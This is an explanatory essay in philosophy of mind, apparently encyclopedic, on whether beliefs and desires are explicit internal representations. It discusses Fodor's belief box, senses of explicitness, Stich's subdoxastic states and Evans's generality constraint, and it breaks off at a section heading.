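# Are beliefs and desires explicit representations?

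## What propositional attitudes are, and what "explicit" can mean

A propositional attitude is a mental state, such as a belief, desire, hope or fear, about a way the world could be. English speakers usually report one with a that-clause, as in "Ana believes that there is beer in the fridge." Most philosophers of mind accept that people have such states but disagree about what it is to have one. Some hold that Ana's belief is a representation inside her, with the content that there is beer in the fridge, and that it guides what she thinks and does. Others hold that Ana has the belief if she behaves, or would behave, as a person with that belief does, regardless of what is happening inside her head. The answer determines what we would have to find out about an infant, a dog or a language model before we could say that it believes anything.

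### Ana and the fridge

Ana gets up from the sofa and walks to the fridge. A visitor asks why, and her flatmate Ben says that she wants a beer and thinks there is one in there. Ben has ascribed a desire and a belief to Ana, and it takes both to explain the walk. If she hadn't wanted a beer, or had thought there was none in the fridge, she would have stayed on the sofa. Philosophers use the term *folk psychology* for this everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by citing their beliefs and desires.

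Ben has given Ana's reason for walking to the fridge, but philosophers have disagreed about whether he has also named the cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* recounts that many philosophers in the first half of the twentieth century, influenced by Wittgenstein and Anscombe, thought that citing a reason makes sense of an action without saying what caused it. Since Donald Davidson, the usual view has been that citing a reason does both. That makes it natural to look for something in Ana that caused the action, though it leaves open what kind of thing it is.

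A proposition is what two sentences have in common when they mean the same thing. "There is beer in the fridge" and "Im Kühlschrank ist Bier" express one proposition in two languages. People can take different attitudes to it. Ana believes it, Ben doubts it, and a visitor hopes it is true. The proposition is the *content* of all three states. "Ana wants a beer" has no that-clause, but philosophers usually read it as reporting a desire that Ana have a beer. So Ana's belief and her desire are different kinds of attitude, and they also have different contents.

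Beliefs and desires also differ in their *direction of fit*. If the fridge is empty, Ana's belief that there is beer in it is false, and she ought to drop it. Her desire for beer to be there is unsatisfied, but she has made no mistake in having it, and she can satisfy it by going to the shop. A belief is supposed to match the world (a mind-to-world direction of fit), while the world is supposed to change to match a desire (world-to-mind). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares beliefs to assertions and desires to commands. A belief and a desire can still have the same content. Ana can believe that there is beer in the fridge or, with no idea what is in it, want that same proposition to be true. Something other than content must therefore make a state a belief and not a desire, presumably what the state does in her.

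A person can have a belief without thinking about it. Ana believes that there is beer in the fridge even while she is asleep. This is usually called a *standing* (or dispositional) belief, and it becomes *occurrent* when the thought comes to mind or guides what she does.

### Why names cannot be swapped

In most sentences, replacing one name for a thing with another can't turn a truth into a falsehood, but in attitude ascriptions it seems that it can. Suppose a brewery sells the same beer under two labels, Alba and Norden. If Ben bought Alba, then he bought Norden. But if Ana believes that there is Alba in the fridge, it does not seem to follow that she believes there is Norden in the fridge. She might deny it, and if she wanted only a Norden, she would go out to the shop for one. The textbook case, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, is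 Lois Lane, who believes that Superman is strong but does not believe that Clark Kent is, although they are the same man.

The natural explanation is that when we ascribe a belief we convey how the believer takes things to be, as well as which things the belief is about. We need that extra information, since it is what lets us predict that Ana will go out. (Some philosophers of language bite the bullet. They hold that Ana does believe there is Norden in the fridge, and that saying so is merely misleading.)

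Philosophers disagree about how finely to divide the contents of beliefs. Robert Stalnaker identifies the content of a belief with the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that, awkwardly, anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 would then seem to believe that the cosine of 0 is 1, and vice versa, because both are true in every possible world. Stalnaker replies that mathematical beliefs are really about sentences, but few have agreed.

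The failure of substitution does not by itself show that Ana has two separate mental labels for the one beer. She may have them, but a philosopher who thinks belief is a matter of behaviour can point instead to two separate patterns in what she does and says.

### Vehicle and content

Ben sticks a note on the fridge door that reads "beer inside". The inscription is the *vehicle*, and it is blue and four centimetres long, properties that its meaning lacks. The meaning, that there is beer in the fridge, is the *content*, and this is what can be true or false. If Ana has an internal representation that there is beer in the fridge, its vehicle is presumably some pattern of activity among her neurons, or of connection strengths between them.

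People easily draw conclusions about contents from facts about vehicles, or the reverse, and this is most misleading when the question is where a belief is. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, distinguishes three ways in which vehicles can carry contents. In local storage, each vehicle carries a single content and each content has a single vehicle. In distributed storage, the vehicle is a pattern spread over many units, none of which stands for anything alone. In what he calls superpositional storage, the patterns overlap, so that the same units, or the same connections between them, help to carry many contents. A neuroscientist who fails to find a single neuron that stands for beer in Ana's brain has therefore ruled out only a very simple kind of vehicle.

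### Four senses of "explicit"

Writers on the mind use "explicit" for at least four different things, and a good deal of apparent disagreement comes from mixing them up.

In the dispute about belief, the most important sense of "explicit" concerns **storage**. A content is explicit in this sense if the system has a distinct internal state with that content, and the state affects processing because of that content. Not everything we believe is explicit in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who believes that there are fewer than 9 planets, fewer than 10, fewer than 11 and so on without end. It is implausible that each of these beliefs has its own entry in memory, and philosophers call the unstored ones *tacit* beliefs.

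Accounts of explicit representation differ on how distinct the representing state must be. For Jerry Fodor, a content is explicit only if a symbol encodes it by the symbol's own syntactic features, roughly as the shape and order of words encode the content of a written sentence. Steiner thinks the brain is unlikely to meet that standard and proposes a weaker one, which requires a distinct physical structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying that content in the system at that time. The structure need not have clean spatial boundaries, and its parts may also do other work, so long as it has a single content of its own. The weaker standard seems better for comparing theories of belief, because on Fodor's the discovery that brains store things in overlapping patterns would rule out explicit belief regardless of what those patterns do.

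In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, Kirsh (1990) proposes instead that information is explicit when a system can **use it without further computation**. For example, "5" and "the fifth root of 3125" refer to the same number, and both can be written down. But most readers have to calculate the number from the second expression, and to that extent the expression leaves it implicit. Someone who has memorised the powers of 5 can recall it. Explicitness in this sense comes in degrees and depends on the reader.

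Kirsh arrived at his account by asking what makes written words a good model of explicitness. A written word has a definite location and a determinate meaning, which it keeps when moved and which readers get at directly. Kirsh then recast these features as demands on processing. As Steiner lists them, the system must be able to separate symbols easily, identify each symbol and its meaning trivially, and read a symbol within its span of attention and in constant time (in a number of steps that does not grow with the size of the task). In addition, what a symbol explicitly encodes depends on the processes it sets off in constant time. In Kirsh's words, explicitness "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed".

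Andy Clark went further and argued that information is also more explicit the more kinds of task a system can use it for. Steiner objects that such accounts confuse what is present in a system with what the system can access. Early stages of vision seem to contain distinct states that carry information about edges or motion, and those states have effects, although a person cannot use them for anything else. He also objects that these accounts would make merely accessible information as explicit as information in use. Both objections seem right if the topic is storage, and they mainly show that storage and readiness for use are different properties. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) tries to combine aspects of both by placing a structural requirement on the vehicle and treating explicitness as a matter of degree.

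"Explicit" can also mean that **the attitude is represented** as well as the fact. Ana may have a state with the content that there is beer in the fridge, but no state with the content that she *believes* this. *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge* (Dienes and Perner, 1998) develops this distinction into a scale of levels.

Finally, psychologists tend to use "explicit" to mean **conscious or reportable**. In a typical memory experiment, people learn word pairs such as bird/truck and stove/desk. Two weeks later they may recall hardly any of the pairs, yet learn the forgotten ones faster the second time. Psychologists say these people have implicit but not explicit memory of the pairs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they may still store the pairs explicitly in the philosopher's sense. Something can even be conscious without being reportable in words, as when a person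 is vividly aware of where a sound came from but can convey it only by pointing.

Ana's case illustrates how these properties can occur separately. Suppose she put a bottle of beer in the fridge on Monday, and a distinct memory of its being there now guides her. She walks to the fridge while arguing with her sister on the phone, without thinking about beer. The content is stored and ready for use, but it is not conscious, and she is not representing herself as a believer. If her sister asked where she was going, she could say. Suppose instead that Ana remembers putting in six bottles and drinking four, and knows that nobody else touches them, but has never inferred that there is beer left. When asked whether there is any, she subtracts and says yes, so she can report a content that she had not stored. In a third version, Ben told her weeks ago about a spare bottle behind the milk, but she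 remembers this only when she moves the milk. That content was stored all along, but she could not use it to decide whether to get up from the sofa. Finally, if she says "I think there's one left, but I could be wrong", she has represented her belief *as* a belief, which none of the other versions required.

### Two questions in one

"Are beliefs and desires explicit representations?" can be a question about Ana or a question about Ben.

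If it is about the believer, the question is whether Ana contains an explicit representation, in the storage sense, that there is beer in the fridge, and whether her belief consists in containing it. Part of the issue is how much Ben commits himself to when he says what she thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) borrows two useful labels for this. If folk psychology has "heavy-duty" commitments, Ben is claiming that Ana has inner states that have contents and cause her to act, whereas if its commitments are "light-duty", his remark can be perfectly good without any such states.

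If the question is about the ascriber, it is whether Ben must represent a relation between a state of Ana's and the way the world is or might be in order to ascribe the belief to her. On the standard account of mindreading (psychologists' word for working out what others think and want), he at least represents her attitude and its content, and understands how attitudes like hers combine to produce action. A representation of this kind, about someone's relation to a representation, is a *metarepresentation*.

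How Ben represents Ana's mind doesn't settle whether Ana has an inner representation of the beer. Ben might picture a sentence in her head and be wrong about what is there. Ana's dog may expect her to go to the fridge simply because she goes every evening at nine, without representing her mind at all, and she may still have an inner representation of the beer.

On the question about the believer, the main positions are these.

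- Representationalists answer that to believe there is beer in the fridge is to have an internal representation with that content which plays the right causal role, and some add that it must play this role in an integrated agent, one whose reasoning and action in general can draw on it.
- Interpretivists, among them Daniel Dennett with his "intentional stance", answer that Ana has the belief if she is well interpreted as having it, that is, if treating her as a rational agent with that belief makes good sense of what she does.
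- Dispositionalists answer that she has it if she is disposed to act, think and (on some versions) feel as a believer would, and that her inner workings matter only so far as they produce those dispositions.
- Self-ascriptivists answer that we have beliefs and desires because we ascribe them to ourselves, which puts the ascriber's question inside the believer.
- Eliminativists answer that there are no beliefs or desires as folk psychology conceives them, any more than there was phlogiston.

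Functionalism is the doctrine that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its typical causes and effects. It can be combined with more than one view on this list. Fodor combined it with representationalism, and Dennett with interpretivism.

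## The case for belief as a relation to an explicit representation

Suppose that when Ben says Ana believes there is beer in the fridge, he is making a claim about what is inside her. On the fullest version of this idea, he is right only if three conditions hold.

1. Ana contains an internal state, r, that means that there is beer in the fridge (the *content condition*).
2. r plays the role in Ana that is characteristic of belief. If Ben had ascribed a desire, r would have to play the role characteristic of desire (the *role condition*).
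3. r is available to Ana as a whole, and not only to one specialised process in her (the *integration condition*).

Aydede, in *Language of Thought Hypothesis*, traces the content and role conditions to Hartry Field and Jerry Fodor. The integration condition comes from a separate debate, in which Stephen Stich and Gareth Evans asked what distinguishes a person's beliefs from the states of subsystems such as early vision. None of these authors seems to have stated all three conditions together, so the proposal combines their work.

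### Field's division

In 1978 Field proposed splitting the question of what belief is into two smaller ones. On his analysis:

S believes that p if and only if S stands in a certain computational relation to a representation that means that p.

A computational relation here is the way processes inside S operate on r, including which ones produce it, which ones use it and what they do as a result. Part (a) therefore concerns only S's inner workings, and part (b) connects those workings to the world.

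Two people can be alike on part (a) and still differ in what their beliefs are about. Suppose a woman across town is physically exactly like Ana and has a kitchen just like hers. The same processes operate in the same way on the same kind of state in both women, so they do not differ on part (a). But Ana's state is about Ana's fridge, and her double's is about another one. If Ben drinks the last beer in Ana's fridge, only Ana's belief becomes false. A complete scan of the two brains would not show which fridge each woman was thinking about.

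The division also helps with an old puzzle. On what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the classical view, due mainly to Frege and Russell, a belief is a relation between a person and a proposition. Frege took propositions to be abstract objects outside space and time, which cannot cause anything, so it is unclear how being related to one could get Ana off the sofa. Field and Fodor add a physical symbol. As Aydede describes it, belief becomes a three-place relation between an agent, a symbol inside the agent and a proposition, and the symbol causes her to get up. This moves the puzzle to part (b), since we still need to explain what it takes for a physical symbol to mean something.

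### The belief box and the desire box

Fodor's theory has the same structure. For each attitude there is a particular psychological relation to internal representations, and believing that p is bearing the belief relation to a representation that means p. Philosophers usually describe this relation with a metaphor from Stephen Schiffer, in which believing something is having a representation of it in your "belief box" and wanting something is having one in your "desire box". The boxes stand for functional roles (patterns of typical causes and effects), not places in the brain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains, "in the belief box" is a placeholder for a role that psychologists have yet to describe precisely.

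With the boxes, we can follow Ana's walk one step at a time.

1. On Monday she sees herself put a bottle in the fridge. Perception produces a representation that there is beer in the fridge, and it goes into her belief box. This means that it stays in memory, and that inference and planning can draw on it.
2. On Tuesday evening, thirst puts a representation that she has a beer into her desire box.
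3. Her belief box also contains a representation that if there is beer in the fridge and she walks over, she will have one. Inference combines this with Monday's representation and adds a new one to the belief box, that if she walks to the fridge she will have a beer.
4. A planning process looks for pairs in which the desire box contains p and the belief box contains "if I do A, then p". It finds such a pair and puts a representation that she walks to the fridge into the desire box.
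5. Her motor system acts on that representation, and she gets up.

If the fridge turns out to be empty, Monday's representation that there is beer in the fridge leaves her belief box, while the representation that she has a beer stays in her desire box. If the representation about the fridge had been in her desire box all along instead, it would have played a different role, and she would have gone straight to the shop.

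On this account, Ana need not represent the rule that the planning process follows in step 4. Fodor applies his slogan, "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", to the states that a process uses, not to the rules built into the process. He gives the same answer to Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early", though it stores no such instruction. Fodor makes a similar exception for tacit beliefs, which need no representation of their own until they start to affect what someone thinks or does. This is a real concession, because ordinary speakers ascribe tacit beliefs in the same words as any others.

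In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences* (1983), Stich uses a thought experiment to work out what r would have to do to belong in the belief box. He imagines that surgeons find a tiny screen in his head, covered with English sentences. If the sentences are the text of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, they are plainly not his beliefs. Matching what he believes would not be enough either, even if the screen kept up with his surroundings, so that a sentence about an elephant appeared when an elephant came into view and vanished when it left. If the surgeons could remove the screen without changing anything he thought or did, the sentences would only be a record of his beliefs. But suppose that an "inference device" scans the screen and adds "Sven loves pasta" when it finds "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian", and that covering either of these stops the new sentence from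 appearing. If the sentences also guide action in a comparable way, Stich thinks we could safely say that beliefs are relations to internal sentences.

Stich's example shows how to test the role condition. We have to find a state that correlates with what someone believes, then interfere with it and see whether the right inferences and actions change, because the correlation alone isn't enough.

### What the arguments are meant to establish

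Stich and Aydede both stress that the theory is an empirical hypothesis about what beliefs are, to be judged against other hypotheses by how well it explains the facts. Fodor and most of his allies do not claim to be analysing what people mean by "believes".

That matters for a proposal about ascriptions. Water is H2O, but someone who asked for water in 1500 was not making a claim about hydrogen. In the same way, Fodor could be right about what is in Ana's head even though Ben claims nothing so specific when he calls her a believer. Getting from the theory of belief to the claim about ascriptions takes a further premise, most plausibly that Ben means to pick out whatever inner state is responsible for the pattern he has noticed in Ana, much as people in 1500 meant to pick out whatever was in the river. Fodor's arguments can show what that state is like, but they can't show that Ben meant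 to refer to an inner state.

A quick argument for explicit representations, which Fodor attributes to the typical cognitive psychologist in a 1980 paper, is not enough on its own. It holds that to think that Marvin is melancholy is to represent Marvin as melancholy, and that nobody can do that without standing in some relation to a representation of Marvin as melancholy. But "represent" may only describe what the thinker does, as "walks with a limp" describes how someone walks without relating them to a separate object, the limp. So we still need arguments about the mechanisms underlying thought.

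### The argument from causal explanation

People predict what others will do very well by citing their beliefs and desires. Fodor thinks the best explanation is that these states exist and cause what we say they cause.

He adds that these causes follow a pattern. Pearce (2016), in *A Pure Representationalist Account of Belief and Desire*, illustrates it with an example. If you believe that John and Mary are dating, you will tend to believe that Mary is dating someone, but that belief won't lead you to believe that Mary enjoys Russian novels. The obvious difference is that the content of the first belief entails that Mary is dating someone and entails nothing about novels. Somehow, one physical state causes another in a way that fits what the two states mean.

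Computers show how a purely physical process can be a piece of reasoning, which was hard to see before they existed. A program can turn "P and Q" into "P" by responding only to the arrangement of the symbols, and if "P and Q" is true, "P" will be true as well. If thoughts are symbols whose form encodes their content, then a process that responds only to their form can still lead from one thought to another in a way that makes sense given their content. This seems to be the best thing about Fodor's theory.

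The fact that beliefs are causes does not by itself show that they are separate inner states. We can say that a glass broke because it was fragile without thinking that it contains a distinct piece of fragility. Klempner (1997), in *A Defense of Intentional Realism*, argues that beliefs and desires are complicated dispositions to behave, and that they still cause actions.

Representationalists do better with cases in which someone has two reasons and acts on only one of them. Suppose that Ana also wants to check whether she left the oven on, and the oven is next to the fridge. She has two reasons to walk over there, but she might have gone only because of the beer. Davidson pointed out that we need a causal "because" to distinguish the reason someone acted on from the reasons she merely had. A representationalist can explain the difference easily, since the planning process used Ana's representations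 about beer and not the ones about the oven. On Klempner's view, the difference has to lie in Ana's dispositions, for example in what she would have done if she had remembered on the way that there was no beer. That may work in simple cases, but it is harder if she would then have thought of the oven and kept walking.

If the argument is sound, it supports separate inner states with contents that processes can use one at a time, though it doesn't require these states to be sentences. The point about inference does require them to have some structure, because a process that goes from "John and Mary are dating" to "Mary is dating someone" has to detect something the two thoughts share.

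### The parallel between thought and speech

We report what people think the way we report what they say. "Ana thinks that there is beer in the fridge" has the same grammar as "Ana said that there is beer in the fridge", and Zeno Vendler found detailed similarities between verbs of thinking and verbs of saying. The similarities extend to meaning, since Ana can assert exactly what she believes. Her belief is true if and only if the sentence embedded in the report is true, and if one such sentence entails another, the first belief entails the second. Stich adds that we speak of beliefs as though they had logical form, as when we say that a belief of the form "All As are B" and one of the form "All Bs are C" tend to cause one of the form "All As are C".

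If beliefs are relations to inner sentences, it makes sense that we naturally report them with sentences. The hypothesis would also explain the example of the beer with two labels. Ana could have an inner sentence containing her word for Alba without having the corresponding sentence containing her word for Norden.

This argument supports sentence-like representations more directly than Fodor's others, but it also seems to be the weakest. We describe a bottle's weight with a number, and relations between the numbers match relations between weights, so that a bottle of 600 grams is twice as heavy as one of 300. This doesn't mean that bottles contain numbers. Sentences may likewise be a convenient scale for describing people's states of mind, which we use because nothing else we have is as fine-grained. The parallel would then show that the relations between beliefs are rich enough for sentences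 to match, but not that beliefs are made of anything like words.

### Productivity and systematicity

Fodor's best-known arguments start from the range of things people can think. Most readers have never wondered how many kilograms of fresh citrus are shipped to Antarctic research stations each year, but they understand the question immediately (an example from Porot and Mandelbaum 2025, *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Thought seems to be *productive*, meaning that a person with finitely many concepts could have unlimited new thoughts, given enough time and memory. The only apparent way this could happen is if thoughts are built from parts that combine by rules that can apply again to their own results.

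The obvious weakness is the phrase "given enough time and memory". Nobody has ever had infinitely many thoughts, and a sceptic can say that we are capable of only a very large finite number. Fodor therefore preferred an argument that needs no infinity. Anyone who can think that Louise called Abdel can also think that Abdel called Louise. More generally, people who can think that a stands in some relation to b can usually think that b stands in that relation to a, a feature of thought called *systematicity*. We should expect these abilities to come together if the thoughts are different arrangements of the same parts. It would be a coincidence if each thought were a single unstructured item, like a sentence learned by heart from a phrase book.

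Much of the evidence for systematicity is about what people say and understand, so it comes from creatures with language. For animals and infants, Porot and Mandelbaum describe a version about learning, in which a creature that can learn that a stands in a relation to b can also learn that b stands in that relation to a.

Klempner accepts that thought is systematic but denies that this requires a language of thought. An interpretivist might say that we would never credit someone with the thought that Louise called Abdel unless they understood what calling is and who the two people are, and that anyone who understands this can also think that Abdel called Louise. On this reply, systematicity partly results from our standards for ascribing thoughts. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why so many creatures meet those standards. Some mechanism must ensure that a creature that can think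 one of these thoughts can also think the other, and reusable parts are still the most natural candidate.

Reusable parts need not be words, however. Egan (1991), in *Propositional Attitudes and the Language of Thought*, separates two claims that Fodor's theory combines. The first is that attitudes are relations to meaningful internal items. The second is that these items have constituent structure like that of sentences. The *language of thought* hypothesis requires both claims, but the three conditions require only the first.

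Maps show the difference between them. A map that can show the church north of the pub can also show the pub north of the church, so maps are systematic, and old symbols can be reused in endless new maps. In 1948 Edward Tolman suggested that rats find their way with mental maps. Psychologists scorned the idea at first, but later experiments supported it. David Armstrong, and later David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, proposed that our beliefs are more like maps than sentences, a view that is compatible with all three conditions.

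Sentences are better suited than maps to representing logically complex thoughts. Ana may believe that if the fridge is empty, then either Ben drank the beer or she miscounted. It's hard to see how a map could represent that, because the negation of a map is not a map, and neither is the disjunction of two maps. Many cognitive scientists, and Fodor himself, therefore allow for mental representations in several formats. Porot and Mandelbaum even consider a mixed system in which logical words can join representations that are not sentences, forming thoughts such as "[map 1] or [map 2]".

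Psychologists have tested whether creatures without language are capable of this kind of logical thought. In one task, an experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups and shows a child that one of them is empty. A child who picks the other cup may have reasoned "A or B; not A; therefore B", but she may only be avoiding the empty cup. A harder version uses two pairs of cups, with a reward in each pair. When the experimenter shows that one cup is empty, the other cup in that pair must contain a reward, while each cup in the second pair has only an even chance. A child who is only avoiding the empty cup has no reason to prefer the certain one. Porot and Mandelbaum report that researchers still disagree about whether animals, or children under 17 months, think with logical operators at all. If they don't, that would count against a sentence-like format in those creatures, but it wouldn't show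 that they lack beliefs or that they believe without representing.

### What makes r mean p

All of this assumes part (b) of Field's analysis. The general strategy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation*, is to explain what our beliefs are about by the meanings of the representations involved. We then have to explain how a pattern of neural activity can mean anything. Most theories start with the parts of r, such as a symbol for beer, and explain the meaning of the whole by what the parts mean and how they combine.

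According to *informational* theories, a symbol means beer because it carries information about beer, as smoke carries information about fire. According to *causal* theories, such as Fodor's, it means beer because there is a lawful connection between beer and the symbol's occurrence.

The main problem for both is misrepresentation. Suppose Ana mistakes a bottle of apple juice for beer in bad light, and the juice causes her beer symbol to occur. If the symbol means whatever reliably causes it, it means "beer, or apple juice in bad light", which wrongly implies that Ana was not mistaken. Beliefs can be false, so a theory of belief must allow for such mistakes. Fodor's solution is that apple juice causes the symbol only because beer does, whereas beer would still cause it if apple juice did not. This correctly counts Ana as mistaken. But it is less clear why the apple juice connection should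 depend on the beer connection, unless the symbol already means beer.

*Teleological* theories, such as Ruth Millikan's, appeal to what a symbol is for. A heart that stops pumping still has the function of pumping, and a symbol can likewise have the function of indicating beer and fail to perform it. These theories therefore account for error more naturally than the causal theories do. But a state's function can leave it unclear what the state represents. A frog's fly detector helped its ancestors catch food, which was nearly always a small, dark, moving thing, so the detector might represent flies, food or small dark things. And since evolution did not select human beings for detecting beer, the function of Ana's symbol has to come from learning or from some more general mechanism.

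On *structural* theories, a system of representations has its content because relations within it mirror relations among the things represented, as distances on a map mirror distances in a town. Error is easy to understand on this view, since a map can put a shop on the wrong side of the street. But any structure mirrors many things, so something else has to determine which town the map represents. Defenders usually appeal to a causal connection or to how the representation is used.

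None of these theories is generally accepted. This is a serious gap in the case for representationalism, but probably not a fatal one, since we can know that something is a map, and even that it is a bad map, without a theory of how maps represent. Still, a representationalist who claims that r means that there is beer in the fridge needs to give a reason for assigning r that content rather than a similar one.

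### Pearce's rival: a difference in content alone

Stephen Pearce accepts the content condition but thinks the role condition has the order of explanation backwards. On his view, belief and desire differ in what they represent, and their different roles follow from that difference.

Pearce begins with a limit on what ordinary representationalism can explain. If you want to get a job and believe that bribing the recruiter will get it, you will tend to bribe the recruiter. If you *believe* that you will get the job, and have the same belief about bribery, you won't. The contents are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. The usual answer is that wanting is, by definition, the kind of state that leads to action when combined with such a belief. Pearce compares this to the doctor in Molière who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". He admits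 that explanations by role are informative. When we are told that Jill took an umbrella because she wanted to stay dry, we learn that she didn't mistake it for a sword, and we can predict that she may cancel her picnic. But an explanation by desire should also make her action reasonable from her point of view, and a bare tendency to take umbrellas doesn't do this.

Pearce proposes instead that to desire that p is to represent p as a *reward*, while to believe that p is simply to represent p. If you represent a job as a reward, trying to get it makes sense. He chooses reward over goodness partly because people can believe that something is good without wanting it, and partly because neuroscientists have evidence that brains keep track of rewards when they learn to pursue goals.

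A view on which desire represents its object as valuable has to face an argument from David Lewis. His target was the claim that how strongly you desire p equals your confidence that p is good. Write V(p) for the strength of the desire and C for confidence:

V(p) = C(p is good).

Lewis also assumed that learning that p is true does not change how much you want it, so that V(p | p) = V(p). Together these give

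C(p is good | p) = C(p is good),

which means that learning p can never change your confidence that p is good. But it clearly can. If you have found out that p is not both true and good, then learning that p is true tells you that it isn't good. Pearce replies that the strength of a desire should go with how good something seems, not with how confident we are that it is good. He also rejects the assumption that learning p leaves the desire as it was. Someone who thinks herself hopelessly unqualified may want a job less when she hears that she will get it, because a firm that would hire her must be badly run. This seems a fair answer to Lewis, and a view about represented reward need not accept his equation in the first place.

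Pearce's theory has more trouble with attitudes that involve no commitment. A mathematician can suppose that the square root of 2 is a fraction in order to refute it. She represents that proposition without believing it. Pearce suggests that merely entertaining p is representing that p is possible. But she may know from the start that the proposition is impossible, and she reasons from the supposition itself, not from a claim that it is possible.

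The best reply to Pearce is that someone can represent having a thing as a reward without wanting it. Ana could read in a report on her own brain that beer is a reward for her, and believe it, while feeling no inclination to get one. Pearce anticipates this reply and suggests that the special content of desire may be impossible to put into words, and that perhaps only the systems for goal-directed learning can produce it. But then the causes and effects of Ana's desire are what distinguish it from her belief about reward, and those are facts about its role. Pearce may well be right that desires represent their objects as rewarding, but he has not shown that we can say which states are desires without mentioning what they do.

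## Why the representations must belong to an integrated agent

Human beings contain many states that carry information and affect what they do, but that nobody would call their beliefs. The integration condition is meant to exclude these states.

Some of the clearest examples come from vision. The psychologist Béla Julesz made pairs of pictures, each a 100-by-100 grid filled at random with black and white dots, and showed one picture to each eye. When the two pictures were identical, people saw no depth. When he shifted a section of one picture sideways, they saw that section in front of the rest or behind it, depending on the direction of the shift. They presumably believed that some dots looked nearer, but they couldn't say why. Some state in their visual systems must have represented the mismatch between the two eyes' images, and that state helped cause their belief. Yet it would be odd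 to say that they *believed* that a dot on the left retina lay slightly closer to the nose than its partner on the right.

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) calls such states *subdoxastic*, from the Greek word for belief. They help cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. He thinks we tell them apart from beliefs by two tests, mostly without noticing.

### Access and inference

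One test is *access to consciousness*. If Ana believes that there is beer in the fridge, and she is attentive, cooperative and sincere, she will say yes when we ask. If she would rather keep quiet, the question will still bring the thought to mind. Stich allows for the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis, provided some mechanism is blocking the usual route to awareness. We are also unaware of retinal mismatches, but there is no sign that any such mechanism is blocking our awareness of them.

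This test gives a less clear answer about an experiment by E. H. Hess. He showed men two almost identical photographs of a young woman, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph, but most could not identify any difference. If Hess had asked them about the pupils, some might well have noticed. Stich thinks the question would have led them to form a new belief, whereas asking a woman for her mother's maiden name brings back a belief she had all along. But he needs a second test to explain why we see the two cases differently.

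That test is *inferential integration*. Beliefs are, in Stich's phrase, "inferentially promiscuous", which means that almost any belief can help produce almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. If one of Hess's men had believed that the pupils were larger in one photograph, and had noticed that the earlobes were larger too, he could have concluded that several features were larger. The state that registered pupil size could make the woman seem more attractive but could not contribute to that conclusion.

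### A rule the speaker cannot reason with

Stich's best example comes from grammar. English speakers happily turn "Who do you want to call?" into "Who do you wanna call?" But most of them reject "Who do you wanna call Ben?" as a way of asking which person should call Ben. Linguists have explained this with a rule, roughly that "want to" cannot contract across the place from which a question word has moved. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that Ana's language faculty stores this rule. (Stich himself doubts that speakers store rules in such a direct form.)

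1. Ana hears "Who do you wanna call Ben?" and at once judges that it is wrong. The stored rule has produced a belief about the sentence.
2. A lecturer convinces her that if English has this contraction rule, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken.
3. She now has the rule in her language faculty and the conditional among her beliefs, but she does not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken.
4. She then reads about the rule in a textbook and believes what she reads. Now she draws the conclusion.

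After step 4, Ana has two states with the same content, and only the one she got from the textbook is a belief. The isolation probably holds in the other direction too. If a later article persuaded her that English has no such rule, she would give up the belief, but the sentence would presumably still sound wrong to her.

Gilbert Harman argued that seeing how far away something is involves inference from cues such as overlap and texture, and that this inference goes all the way back to the stimulation of the retina. Since the perceiver uses these stimulations "in the way one uses beliefs in inference", Harman thought there was some reason to say that the perceiver believes them. Stich accepts that something like inference may go on deep inside perception, but he denies that inference relates only beliefs to one another.

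This dispute is partly about a question of fact, which is whether the states we ordinarily call beliefs form one widely connected system while subdoxastic states sit in separate special-purpose systems. If they do, a psychologist who followed Harman would have to invent a new word for the connected states. The case also shows why a loose version of the role condition isn't enough. Serving as a premise in some inference is part of the role of belief, but states in early vision may do that too.

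Stich's two tests, access and integration, could also give different results. A later essay with the same title as his, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes an imaginary person who can bring a syntactic principle to mind and is disposed to judge it true, but whose representation of it remains cut off from her other beliefs. We might say that she believes the principle but is strangely obtuse about what follows from it. The opposite case is easier to find in real life. Ana's dog can't report anything, but it may have a state that helps it find food, avoid a rival and get home. If animals and infants can have beliefs, belief can't require the ability to report it, and integration looks like the better test. Stich suspected that access and integration go together in adults for some underlying reason, but he didn't know what.

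### The generality constraint

In the early 1980s Gareth Evans set out a related requirement, which he called the *generality constraint*. Anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G. For example, if Ana can think that the beer is cold and that Ben is tired, she can also think that Ben is cold. (Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense, such as the thought that Tuesday is cold to the touch.)

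Evans's claim resembles the systematicity of thought, but Fodor offered systematicity as a fact about thinkers that a theory of mind ought to explain, whereas Evans was stating what it takes for a state to be a thought. For Evans, a creature that seemed to have one thought but could never recombine its parts into others would not really be thinking it.

Stich asks what a person can infer from a state as a whole. Evans's constraint adds that the person must be able to use the parts of its content to think about other things. A state in Ana's visual system may represent that a dot is slightly displaced, and Ana can think about Ben's car, but her visual system cannot represent that Ben's car is displaced by that amount.

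A specialised system can recombine its own elements freely, as a language faculty presumably does with words and grammatical categories. It fails the generality constraint only if its elements must also combine with everything else Ana can think about. The constraint therefore helps separate beliefs from subdoxastic states only once we have decided which concepts belong to a single thinker, and that decision already relies on some notion of integration.

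Evans also pointed out that when a rat learns to avoid a poisoned food, it shows this only by not eating it. A person who believes that the food is poisonous may avoid it too, but she may also warn a friend about it or serve it to an enemy, depending on her other beliefs and desires.

### What Ana does and what her visual system does

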